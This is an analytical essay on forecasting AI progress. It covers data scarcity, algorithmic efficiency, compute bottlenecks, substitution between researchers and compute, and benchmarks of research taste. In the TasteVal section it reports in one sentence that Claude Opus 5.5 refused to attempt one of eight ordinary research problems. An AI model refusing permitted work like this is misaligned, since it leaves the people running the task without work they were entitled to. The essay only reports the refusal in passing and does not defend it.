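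Reinforcement learning can improve a model beyond the human examples it learned from, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. But the model takes hundreds or thousands of steps before it gets a single reward, and the skills it learns transfer only weakly to tasks outside its training environments. No one has a good estimate of how much text a training environment can replace. Epoch AI found too little public data on reinforcement learning to work out even how fast its use of compute is growing.

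### When was text supposed to run out?

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality English text by 2024, according to Muennighoff and colleagues. In the 2024 version of their forecast, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that developers would be using all public human text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

For the newer forecast, Villalobos and colleagues reduced the 510 trillion tokens to allow for poor-quality text, keeping between 10% and 40%, and then raised the figure again because models can repeat what is left. This gave an effective supply of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate demand reaches supply in

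$$\frac{\log(400/10)}{\log 2.4} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}$$

By the same calculation, a method that makes data go $g$ times as far postpones the date by $\log g/\log 2.4$ years.

| Method | Gain in effective data | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes over the same text | 3.7 times | 1.5 years |
| Strong weight decay and unlimited ensembles | 5.2 times | 1.9 years |
| Rewritten and lengthened documents | 1.8 times | 0.7 years |
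| All images and video, if as useful as text | 4.2 times | 1.6 years |

The forecast already includes repetition. If the other three gains all held at full scale and their effects multiplied, they would make data go 39 times as far and move the median year from 2028 to about 2032. This is optimistic, because the researchers measured the gains from ensembles and rewriting on a few hundred million tokens and with far more compute than labs can spare. To avoid the limit indefinitely, developers would have to make data go 2.4 times as far every year, or find ways to improve models that don't need ever more text.

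The 2024 date passed without a visible stall, partly because the supply of good text was larger than it had seemed. Researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than books and other curated sources. Reinforcement learning also became a major source of progress. Forethought thinks that the limited supply of good web text held AI back in 2025, but that new techniques kept up the overall pace. This is plausible but hard to verify, since nobody can observe how fast AI would have improved with more text. The revised forecast can't be judged yet because its range has only just begun. It predicts when developers will have used all public text, which may be well before or after a lack of data slows AI down.

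### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

Millidge argues that better data accounts for much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. The Chinese model Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which Millidge attributes mainly to a larger training set that is much closer to benchmark tasks. Millidge acknowledges having little systematic evidence, but proposes testing the claim by training old and new model designs on old and new data and comparing the results.

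In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website published an experiment of this kind, *pretraining progress is mostly data*. It combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP per run, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, while better recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

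Multiplied together, these would make a 44-fold gain. But in the experiment, both improvements together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, so the two gains seem to overlap. Data supplies 92% of the doublings in the 15-fold gain if it comes first, and 52% if the recipes come first. On this evidence, Millidge is right that data contributed at least half, for small models and before reinforcement learning.

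The result may not hold for the largest models. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so they gain more from careful filtering. Many improvements to model design also make huge training runs possible, a benefit that tests with small runs can't measure. And the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in English, so they may favour some datasets over others.

If Millidge is right about the largest models too, past efficiency gains are a poor guide to future ones. Most of the datasets in the experiment came from filtering the same collection of web pages, and developers can improve a fixed collection only so far. But AI systems could probably do this filtering well, because they can train small models on different selections of text and see which does best. Progress on data could therefore speed up for a while, even as the remaining gains shrink.

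### Could AI learn to need less data?

Forethought accepts that a lack of data, such as examples of good research judgement, could delay the point at which AI can do AI research without people. But it argues that once AI reaches that point, a lack of data won't stop progress from accelerating. Gains in algorithmic efficiency don't depend on ever more data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. AI researchers could therefore find methods that learn from far fewer examples. People show that such learning is possible, since today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person takes in over a lifetime.

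Forethought expects two data problems as AI advances. Developers now improve data largely by drawing on human experts and on things people have built, but AI that surpasses people will have to produce better examples itself. New techniques will also lack the millions of tutorials and programs from which models learned the current ones. Forethought expects each problem to lengthen all later steps by about the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate. For example, two successive steps that would have taken four months and one month might instead take six months and one and a half.

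This conclusion depends on the proportion staying roughly constant. In the example, the second step would still be faster than the first unless the slowdown factor grew fourfold between them. Forethought expects the factor to stay constant because neither step can use human examples of the new skills. That seems reasonable, but no one has tested whether producing better data gets harder for AI as it moves further from anything people have done.

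The evidence that AI will come to need much less data is weaker. Ensembles and rewriting together make data go about nine times as far, which closes only about one of the five or six factors of ten between models and people. They also use huge amounts of compute, whereas compute grows slowly in Forethought's scenario. Forethought says it is unclear how much the data needed for training has fallen over time. It is more hopeful about models learning from what they read while working, without retraining, which already takes far fewer examples. A reader of the essay objected that good research judgement may depend on learning quickly from few examples, in which case AI would need the new methods before the acceleration could begin.

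### Skills that take years to observe

Even a very efficient learner needs some experience of the job. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each occupation could record their screens and surroundings for four months, which would give AI about 300 years of experience in each one. It expects AI to be able to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the acceleration.

Companies may refuse to hand over such records, since their knowledge often keeps them ahead of rivals. Forethought replies that AI developers could pay very high prices or promise to use a company's data only for that company. It also gives an example in which a deal fails. Three firms earn $1 each, and the industry would earn $9 if all three shared their data. If only two share, the industry earns $5, and the third firm takes $4 of that because it controls the missing data. An equal split of the $9 would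 give each firm only $3, so each has a reason to hold out.

Recording more people captures more rare events, but it doesn't help with slow feedback. Three hundred years of experience, gathered in four months by recording many people at once, would include about eight examples of an event that happens once in a 40-year career, which might be enough for a fast learner. But it would not include any two-year project from start to finish. For a drug trial, a crop or a new building, the result of today's decision arrives long after the recording ends. Old records can fill some of this gap where they exist, though they usually show what happened and not what a different choice would have led to.

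When each trial depends on the result of the last, time becomes the limit. Ten three-month rounds of experiments take two and a half years, however many laboratories work in parallel. A method that learns enough from four rounds would take one year, and an accurate simulation could replace some rounds. Better learning can't reduce the total time below the length of the slowest essential experiment. AI research has less of this problem because most of its experiments run on computers and many finish within days. AI could therefore become far better at improving AI while it still lacks the experience to do slower kinds of work.

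## If computing growth slows, do algorithms keep improving?

Algorithms would almost certainly keep improving if computing power grew more slowly, but probably not as fast as in recent years. Some methods save more compute in larger training runs, and researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to new methods. A forecaster who projects compute and algorithms as two separate trends ignores both links and will underestimate how much a compute shortage would slow AI progress, though the size of the error is disputed.

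### How fast algorithms have improved

The common estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to Tadepalli, they found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year. The estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

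Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate (December 2025) and the Epoch AI essay's tenfold estimate (February 2026) also include some of the gains from later stages of training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reached an estimate of 3.5-fold by working backwards from the growth of METR's time horizon.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
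|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (with updated data) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores | 6-fold | 10 and 20 by two other methods |
| Epoch AI essay | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The Epoch AI essay cites a finding that early reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, improved scores on science and mathematics tests by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. Including this gain raises the estimated rate of algorithmic progress across all of training, even if pretraining improves no faster than before.

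Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on which models are compared. The post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. A commenter objected that the result depends heavily on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both companies are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any decent model that later matches theirs looks like a major algorithmic advance. The rate may be right for a company that is catching up, but it overstates how quickly the best methods improve.

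All of these estimates come from periods when compute was growing, so they can't show how much of the improvement would have happened without that growth.

### Gains that depend on scale

The 2024 study estimated that algorithmic gains from 2012 to 2023 totaled 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace those gains to particular inventions. They trained a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the older version needed.

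Most components made little difference. A newer activation function (the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input) improved efficiency by 17%, and a newer way of encoding word order improved it by 44%. Changing the learning rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%. The two most helpful changes each nearly doubled efficiency. One moved a step that keeps the model's internal numbers in a stable range, and the other was a better procedure for adjusting parameters.

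The gains also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements at once, efficiency fell 1.3-fold, or 2.7-fold by another measure, less than the 3.4-fold loss predicted by multiplying the separate effects. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine may work worse there than it did in the Model T, which would make the modern engine look more valuable than it was.

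They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at eight sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the run, while later improvements to the Transformer helped about equally at every size tested. The Chinchilla rule brought a second gain that depends on scale. Developers had been following earlier advice to spend most of their extra compute on larger models, and the new rule was to increase data just as fast. Gundlach and colleagues estimated from scaling formulas, without training models to test it, that this change brought a nearly tenfold gain for the largest runs of 2025.

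The November 2025 version of the paper accounts for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale contributed 2,700-fold, which leaves only about 2.6-fold for everything else, or about 9% a year over 11 years. The remaining factor of about 3.2 between 6,930-fold and 22,000-fold could come from better data or many small improvements.

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the older design used for comparison. A lab could train ever larger models with one fixed modern design. By Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, its efficiency would still rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it would not rise at all relative to an ordinary Transformer.

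The figure of 9% a year probably understates what researchers can achieve without larger runs. The experiments left out improvements in data, and extensive tuning might have made the LSTMs scale better. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the training needed to reach GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Neither the switch from LSTMs nor larger runs can explain that fall, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer and its performance is a modest, fixed target. Better data may explain some of it.

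### The same history can lead to different futures

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year through better chips (1.5-fold), more spending on chips (2.5-fold) and better algorithms. If spending on chips stopped growing, the same calculation would still give fourfold growth a year.

That calculation uses the usual formula for capability, $A\cdot T$, in which algorithms ($A$) improve independently of training compute ($T$). Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme alternative, $\min(A,T)\cdot T$, which can fit the same historical record but implies that progress stops when compute stops growing. Under this formula, even a sudden large improvement in algorithms would add nothing until training runs got larger.

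Cunningham and colleagues also give a more hopeful reading of the evidence on scale. Researchers may have found methods that work best in large runs because they expected to do large runs. A lab with little compute has no reason to look for such methods and couldn't test them if it found any. If compute stopped growing, labs could try to get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. The 700-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 fits this reading, since it shows that there is still a lot of room for improvement when the target is modest. But nobody knows how quickly a large lab could switch to this kind of research, or whether methods that save compute at GPT-2's level would also help it build something better than today's best models.

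In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) says that how much scale distorts the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on how often companies update their baseline. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. Testing the 2026 methods with $10^{25}$ FLOP, the amount used in 2025, would remove the effect of scale. If the 2025 methods need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match the model from that test, the gain is 2.5-fold.

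Davidson thinks companies do compare new methods with recent ones, and concludes the distortion is small. In the example, removing it leaves about three quarters of the yearly doublings. The comparison with LSTMs is much more distorted, because it credits an old invention with many years of growth in compute. Davidson calls on companies to publish the test results at both sizes, which would settle much of this dispute.

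### A forecast for slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues model the other link, in which compute pays for the experiments that produce better algorithms. In the notation used here, their model is

$$Y = F(A\cdot T), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $Y$ is the time horizon, $F$ converts effective compute into a time horizon, and $E$ is experimental compute. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much faster discoveries come when a lab runs more experiments, and $\beta$ sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate.

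Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments each use a constant share of a lab's compute. They infer that $F$ is a power law because compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under these assumptions, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The table compares this model with the two formulas. In each row, compute has been growing fourfold a year and effective compute 16-fold. For the middle row I set $\lambda = \beta = 1$, so doubling the number of experiments doubles the rate of discovery.

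| How algorithms improve | Five-year growth if compute still grows 4-fold a year | If compute only doubles each year | If compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| On their own ($A\cdot T$) | 1 million | 33,000 | 1,000 |
| Through experiments | 1 million | 2,000 | 8 |
| Only with larger runs ($\min(A,T)\cdot T$) | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 |

The lower two rows show similar results for a slowdown, but a lab could respond to them differently. If experiments are the limit, the lab can train smaller final models and give the chips to its researchers, but that makes things worse if good methods need large runs.

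To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods were nearly the same. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and 95% after a correction for how well each model balanced size and data. The line seemed to flatten slightly at the top. This is modest support, because the test covered only two families and many of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

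The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information, and assumes that growth then continues at its 2029 to 2030 rate. In this scenario, compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterwards. AI reaches a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If the AI has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

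Adding human researchers to the model as a separate input makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Allowing for the flattening has a much larger effect, because it delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

That pessimistic version has already proved wrong. The best models had reached a one-week time horizon by November 2026, roughly a year earlier than the old seven-month doubling time implied, even though compute growth had not sped up to match. So the time horizon has not kept growing in proportion to compute. The main forecast is harder to judge, because its predicted slowdown doesn't start until about 2028.

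AI now does part of the research, which may explain the faster progress. The model leaves this out because it treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithms. That assumption rules out a self-sustaining acceleration from software, and Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until such an acceleration begins. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic sets that threshold at twice the fastest pace of progress sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

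Forecasts that allow for such feedback can give much shorter delays. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies limit research on AI capabilities to 15% of their compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would postpone a runaway acceleration by one year. The cap would be a severe cut, since in their example of a company's current split, this research uses 64% of compute.

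### Small training runs at the frontier

In December 2026 Anthropic released some of the information that outside forecasters had lacked. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP of training compute, and public estimates had typically been too high. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

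A training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP is small by the standards of earlier forecasts. It is about 2.5 times the size of the run that produced Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, but the largest runs would have reached $8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP by August 2026 on the trend that Epoch AI extended in its 2024 study. Some of the best models of 2026 therefore used less than an eighth of the compute that the trend implied.

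*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Vladimir Nesov comments there that "most" still leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. The statement also covers only released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models, and that the latest was clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

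Kaplan's two claims are compatible because a final training run uses only a small part of the compute for research. A lab might have 10 units of compute and use 1 for its final run and 9 for experiments. Two years later it has 160 units and still uses 1 for the final run, so it can spend 159 on experiments, which lead to much better methods. In growth accounting, the entire improvement counts as algorithmic progress because training compute didn't change. But with only 9 units for experiments, the lab would have found fewer of those methods.

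This evidence counts against the extreme formula in which algorithms help only if training runs grow. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if *all* compute stopped growing, because Anthropic's total spending on compute has kept growing quickly. Small final runs are therefore compatible with Whitfill and colleagues' view that experiments drive progress, but they conflict with the assumption that final runs and experiments grow together.

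If public estimates of training compute are too high, forecasters have also been underestimating algorithmic progress. If the overestimate grows from nothing to threefold over two years, it lowers the measured rate of progress by a factor of 1.7 a year, so a measured gain of sixfold a year would really be about tenfold.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to training compute rather than algorithms, the opposite of Kaplan's conclusion. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithms shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. The two accounts probably differ partly because they cover different periods. At four- to fivefold growth a year, compute takes about six years to grow 5,000-fold, so most of that growth came before the models Kaplan describes. Kaplan's "algorithmic progress" also includes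 Anthropic's private methods, which the 7.5-fold figure leaves out. The study also found that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for a given capability.

### Chinese laboratories under chip controls

US export controls limit Chinese companies' access to the most advanced AI chips, so their progress is a rough natural experiment in whether algorithms keep improving when compute is limited. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and argues that this advantage matters more than a lead of a few months in research.

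If effective compute grows 16-fold a year and both countries have equally good algorithms, a lab with one-ninth of the training compute is about 9 months behind under $A\cdot T$. Under $\min(A,T)\cdot T$, the shortage counts twice, and the lab is about 19 months behind. A gap of only a few months is smaller than either estimate and suggests that Chinese developers have made up for much of the missing compute.

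However, the ninefold figure compares countries, and a company can concentrate its chips on one model. If a frontier model needs less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, a lab with far fewer chips than Anthropic can still complete the final training run. The shortage will mostly limit how many experiments the lab can do, and it can skip some by copying methods others have already tested.

A developer short of chips can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Epoch AI essay gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation also makes algorithmic progress harder to measure. Forecasters normally count only the compute used to train the smaller model, so the gain from the stronger model's compute looks like an improvement in algorithms.

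In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months and with less training compute. According to the Epoch AI essay, this is unsurprising if efficiency improves several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation, though distillation doesn't fully explain how Chinese labs have been catching up. Good methods could plausibly account for much of the catch-up, since the 61-fold difference in efficiency between developers is far larger than the ninefold difference in compute.

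The Chinese case is therefore better evidence about followers than about a worldwide slowdown. If compute stopped growing everywhere, the leading labs would have no stronger model to learn from and no one else's large experiments to copy. It would be more informative if American companies blocked distillation while Chinese labs kept the same access to chips. A sudden widening of the gap would then show how much of the Chinese labs' apparent efficiency had depended on American compute.

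## Can more or better researchers make up for scarce compute?

Better researchers can make up for part of a compute shortage because they learn more from each experiment. Adding more researchers of the same quality helps less, since they all need chips to test their ideas. On a set of small research problems in October 2026, the best AI model needed less than half as much experimental compute as skilled people. Nobody has shown that this holds for the much larger experiments used to develop leading models, and the economic data do not settle the question.

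### The objection

A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers and no extra chips would soon have far more ideas than it could test. Sceptics accept that the new researchers would use the chips more carefully at first, but they argue that ideas keep getting harder to find. Once every experiment was well designed, each further discovery would take more compute, and progress would slow.

The value of the extra labour depends on how well researchers can judge which experiments to run. Suppose a lab has chips for 10 experiments a week and one idea in eight works, so it finds 1.25 improvements a week on average. AI then lets it prepare 80 experiments a week instead of 10. If it chooses which 10 to run at random, it still averages 1.25 improvements. If it could always tell which ideas would work, it would find 10 with the same chips.

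Economists state the objection with the CES function. If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, the pace of research has a ceiling, however many researchers the lab adds. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates this ceiling for several values of σ, giving compute and labour equal weight. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two thirds for OpenAI, which is roughly compute's share of the company's research spending. The table shows how much this change in weight affects the ceiling, with research starting at a speed of 1.

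| σ | 1,000 times the labour, equal weights | Unlimited labour, equal weights | Unlimited labour, compute weighted two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

Epoch AI used a σ of about 0.7, from a study of US manufacturing, to argue that an acceleration driven by software alone would soon end. Davidson cites estimates for the wider economy that range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Even if σ is 1, so that there is no ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up research, a tenfold speed-up takes 1,000 times the labour when compute has two thirds of the weight.

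### Estimates from company budgets

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for AI research itself from how four labs changed their mix of compute and staff as prices changed. Their regression used 27 yearly observations, though the years they list for each company add up to only 25, and it gave each company a separate baseline. It put σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this evidence, labs can easily replace compute with labour.

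They got the opposite answer when they measured the compute input in near-frontier experiments, meaning tests comparable in size to the company's largest training runs. If research compute is $E$ and training compute is $T$, the number of such experiments is

$$N = \frac{xE}{T}$$

where $x$ allows for learning from smaller tests. If tests a thousandth of the size are just as informative, $x$ is 1,000. The estimate of σ was now −0.10. The model does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments are needed in fixed proportions.

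The answer reverses because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute, the size of training runs and total research compute both grow eightfold, and the number of researchers stays the same. Compute per researcher has risen eightfold after a twofold change in relative prices, so σ appears to be 3. But a near-frontier experiment now uses eight times as much compute, so it costs four times as much relative to wages. The lab runs the same number of these experiments per researcher as before, so σ appears to be 0 when measured in experiments.

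The weakest part of the data is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu could not observe. They inferred from a press report on OpenAI's 2024 spending that research compute was a third of training compute, and applied that ratio to every company and year. But Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments as on final training runs that year. Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, because the error then changes only the constant in the regression.

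If the ratio changed over time, the estimates could be seriously distorted. If research compute in the example had grown fourfold instead of eightfold, σ would be 2 for raw compute and 0.5 for experiments. The first value still means that compute and labour are substitutes, but the second is far from strict complements. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the result for experiments could be badly wrong, since a fixed ratio assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. That regression explains 98% of the variation, but this isn't reassuring because they calculated research compute from training compute and then used training compute to explain it.

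Gaps in the wage data seem to have little effect on the results. Financial statements cover DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and Whitfill and Wu filled most of the gaps from job advertisements and salary websites. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, gives estimates of 2.30 for compute and −0.01 for experiments, close to the main results.

How the price of compute is calculated matters more. Another method lowers the estimate for raw compute from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but this drop crosses 1, the line between substitutes and complements. At 0.89, compute would still be only a mild bottleneck, with a ceiling of about 30 times the present speed if compute has two thirds of the weight. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily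 be 1.

Companies also choose staff and compute together. A discovery that makes compute more useful can lead a lab to buy more of it per employee and to pay more for people who know how to use it. The extra compute then looks like a response to higher wages. To reduce this problem, Whitfill and Wu used general wage levels in each company's area to predict what it had to pay its staff. The estimates barely changed, to 2.77 and 0.13. This method removes the effect of pay rises specific to AI, but not the effect of the discovery that larger models work much better, because local wages were rising over the same years.

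So the estimates neither refute nor prove the objection. Whether it is right depends largely on how well small experiments predict results in large models, and company budgets don't measure that.

### Why compute might not bind soon

Davidson thinks the figures from other industries are a poor guide to AI research. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. They measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Companies also get better at using a plentiful input over time, and Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise a lab's research in days or weeks.

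But the case for rapid acceleration relies on the same kind of extrapolation. Ho and Whitfill point out that the standard model of research was designed for whole economies, where inputs grow by a few per cent a year. Taken literally, it implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes. In reality, they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Doubt about the CES function therefore makes the ceiling less certain without giving a reason to expect a higher one.

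Labs might also learn what they need from small experiments, using an ever smaller fraction of their compute for each. This works well for improvements that help equally at every size, but a lab that tested only small models could reject ideas that, like the Transformer, help most in large runs. Very good researchers might be able to predict which ideas will scale, but they would probably need results from some large runs to learn how.

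Researchers with better ideas also need fewer trials. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. Their median guess was six times faster. That would be a large effect from a difference in skill that already exists among people, but the estimate rests on only eight guesses. The best researchers may also owe some of their judgement to the many experiments they have seen, and that experience goes out of date as methods change. If so, a shortage of experiments would eventually make their judgement worse.

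Davidson's most important argument is that better algorithms let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the lab can train twice as many models of a given capability. One reply is that researchers need experiments near the frontier, and better algorithms also move the frontier. If each experiment uses 1% of a lab's compute, the lab can run 100 of them, however good its algorithms are.

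Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it used to, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This is a good argument against a strict bottleneck, but a leading lab's own compute is a better test than the world's. According to Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year after ChatGPT launched, while its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. Each dollar also bought more compute every year. OpenAI could therefore probably run about as many near-frontier experiments as before, with many more people to plan them, so we can't learn from its history what happens when those experiments become scarce.

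Finally, Davidson finds the ceilings implausible. With abundant labour, a lab could stop failing experiments early, improve all its software and look for methods that need little compute, and only one of these routes has to work. Davidson therefore doubts that the maximum speed-up is below 10, and thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. But some of these gains would run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that uses chips at half their potential speed, so better code can at most double the program's speed. Davidson's figures also assume that compute and labour have equal weights. If compute's weight is two thirds, the ceiling at σ = 0.83 falls from 32 to 7.6.

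Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, despite any shortage of chips.

### A direct test of judgement

AI researchers call good judgement about what to try "research taste". *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides it into strategic taste, which is picking the right problem, and tactical taste, which is finding a good way to solve it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures tactical taste by how much experimental compute it saves.

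Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. In each attempt, the AI model under test planned experiments and interpreted the results but wrote no code. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments on a single H100 chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. About three experts, and always at least two, attempted each problem, and the best of their attempts became the standard for comparison.

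A model that needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused to attempt one of the eight problems, but comparing everyone on the other seven hardly changed the result. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

This is good evidence that judgement can replace some compute, and the best models are improving quickly. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends can differ because scores rise slowly near the end of an attempt. If an expert works for 40 hours and spends the last 20 gaining the final 5%, a model that reaches the same score in 20 hours has a multiplier of 2,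 but its score at 20 hours is only about 5% ahead of the expert's. A multiplier of 2.3 therefore doesn't mean the model makes 2.3 times as much progress.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking could replace experiments. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It then got 1.38 times as much out of its chip time, though the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain. The extra thinking cost roughly $140 per attempt, compared with $100 for the full 40 hours on the chip, so renting more chip time would have been cheaper. But a large experiment, using 1% of the compute in GPT-4.5's final run, would cost over $1 million, so a lot of extra thinking would be worth paying for if it avoided one.

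A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best models closed about half the gap between the error of a simple guess (that the score would be the same as last time) and the lowest error possible given random variation.

### What fixed problems leave out

Researchers have to decide what to work on, and models seem weaker at this. In August 2026, Anthropic published TASTE, a test in which models chose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. The test measures agreement with the researchers, not which proposal would have worked, so a model with better judgement than theirs would also lose marks when it disagreed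 with them.

The problems in TasteVal also came with a clear, quick score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores. Still, a fall of about half is plausible, since a researcher without a reliable score has to use compute to find out whether an idea worked.

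None of the 540 classified submissions contained a truly new component. Both the models and the experts mostly adjusted or combined known methods, so the test can't show whether people or models are better at inventing something new. People had one clear advantage. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. In a frontier lab, a false improvement could waste a very expensive training run.

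Using a fixed coding agent separates judgement from programming skill, but in ordinary research the two affect each other. Someone who writes the code may notice a bug or a strange result that never gets into a report. Using a separate coder made little difference for Opus 4.8, which had a multiplier of 0.84 with one and 0.80 when it did everything itself. A bigger limitation is that each attempt used one chip and ran one experiment at a time. A multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same chip, which doesn't show that a lab running thousands of experiments in parallel could manage with half its chips.

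### How much faster is research already?

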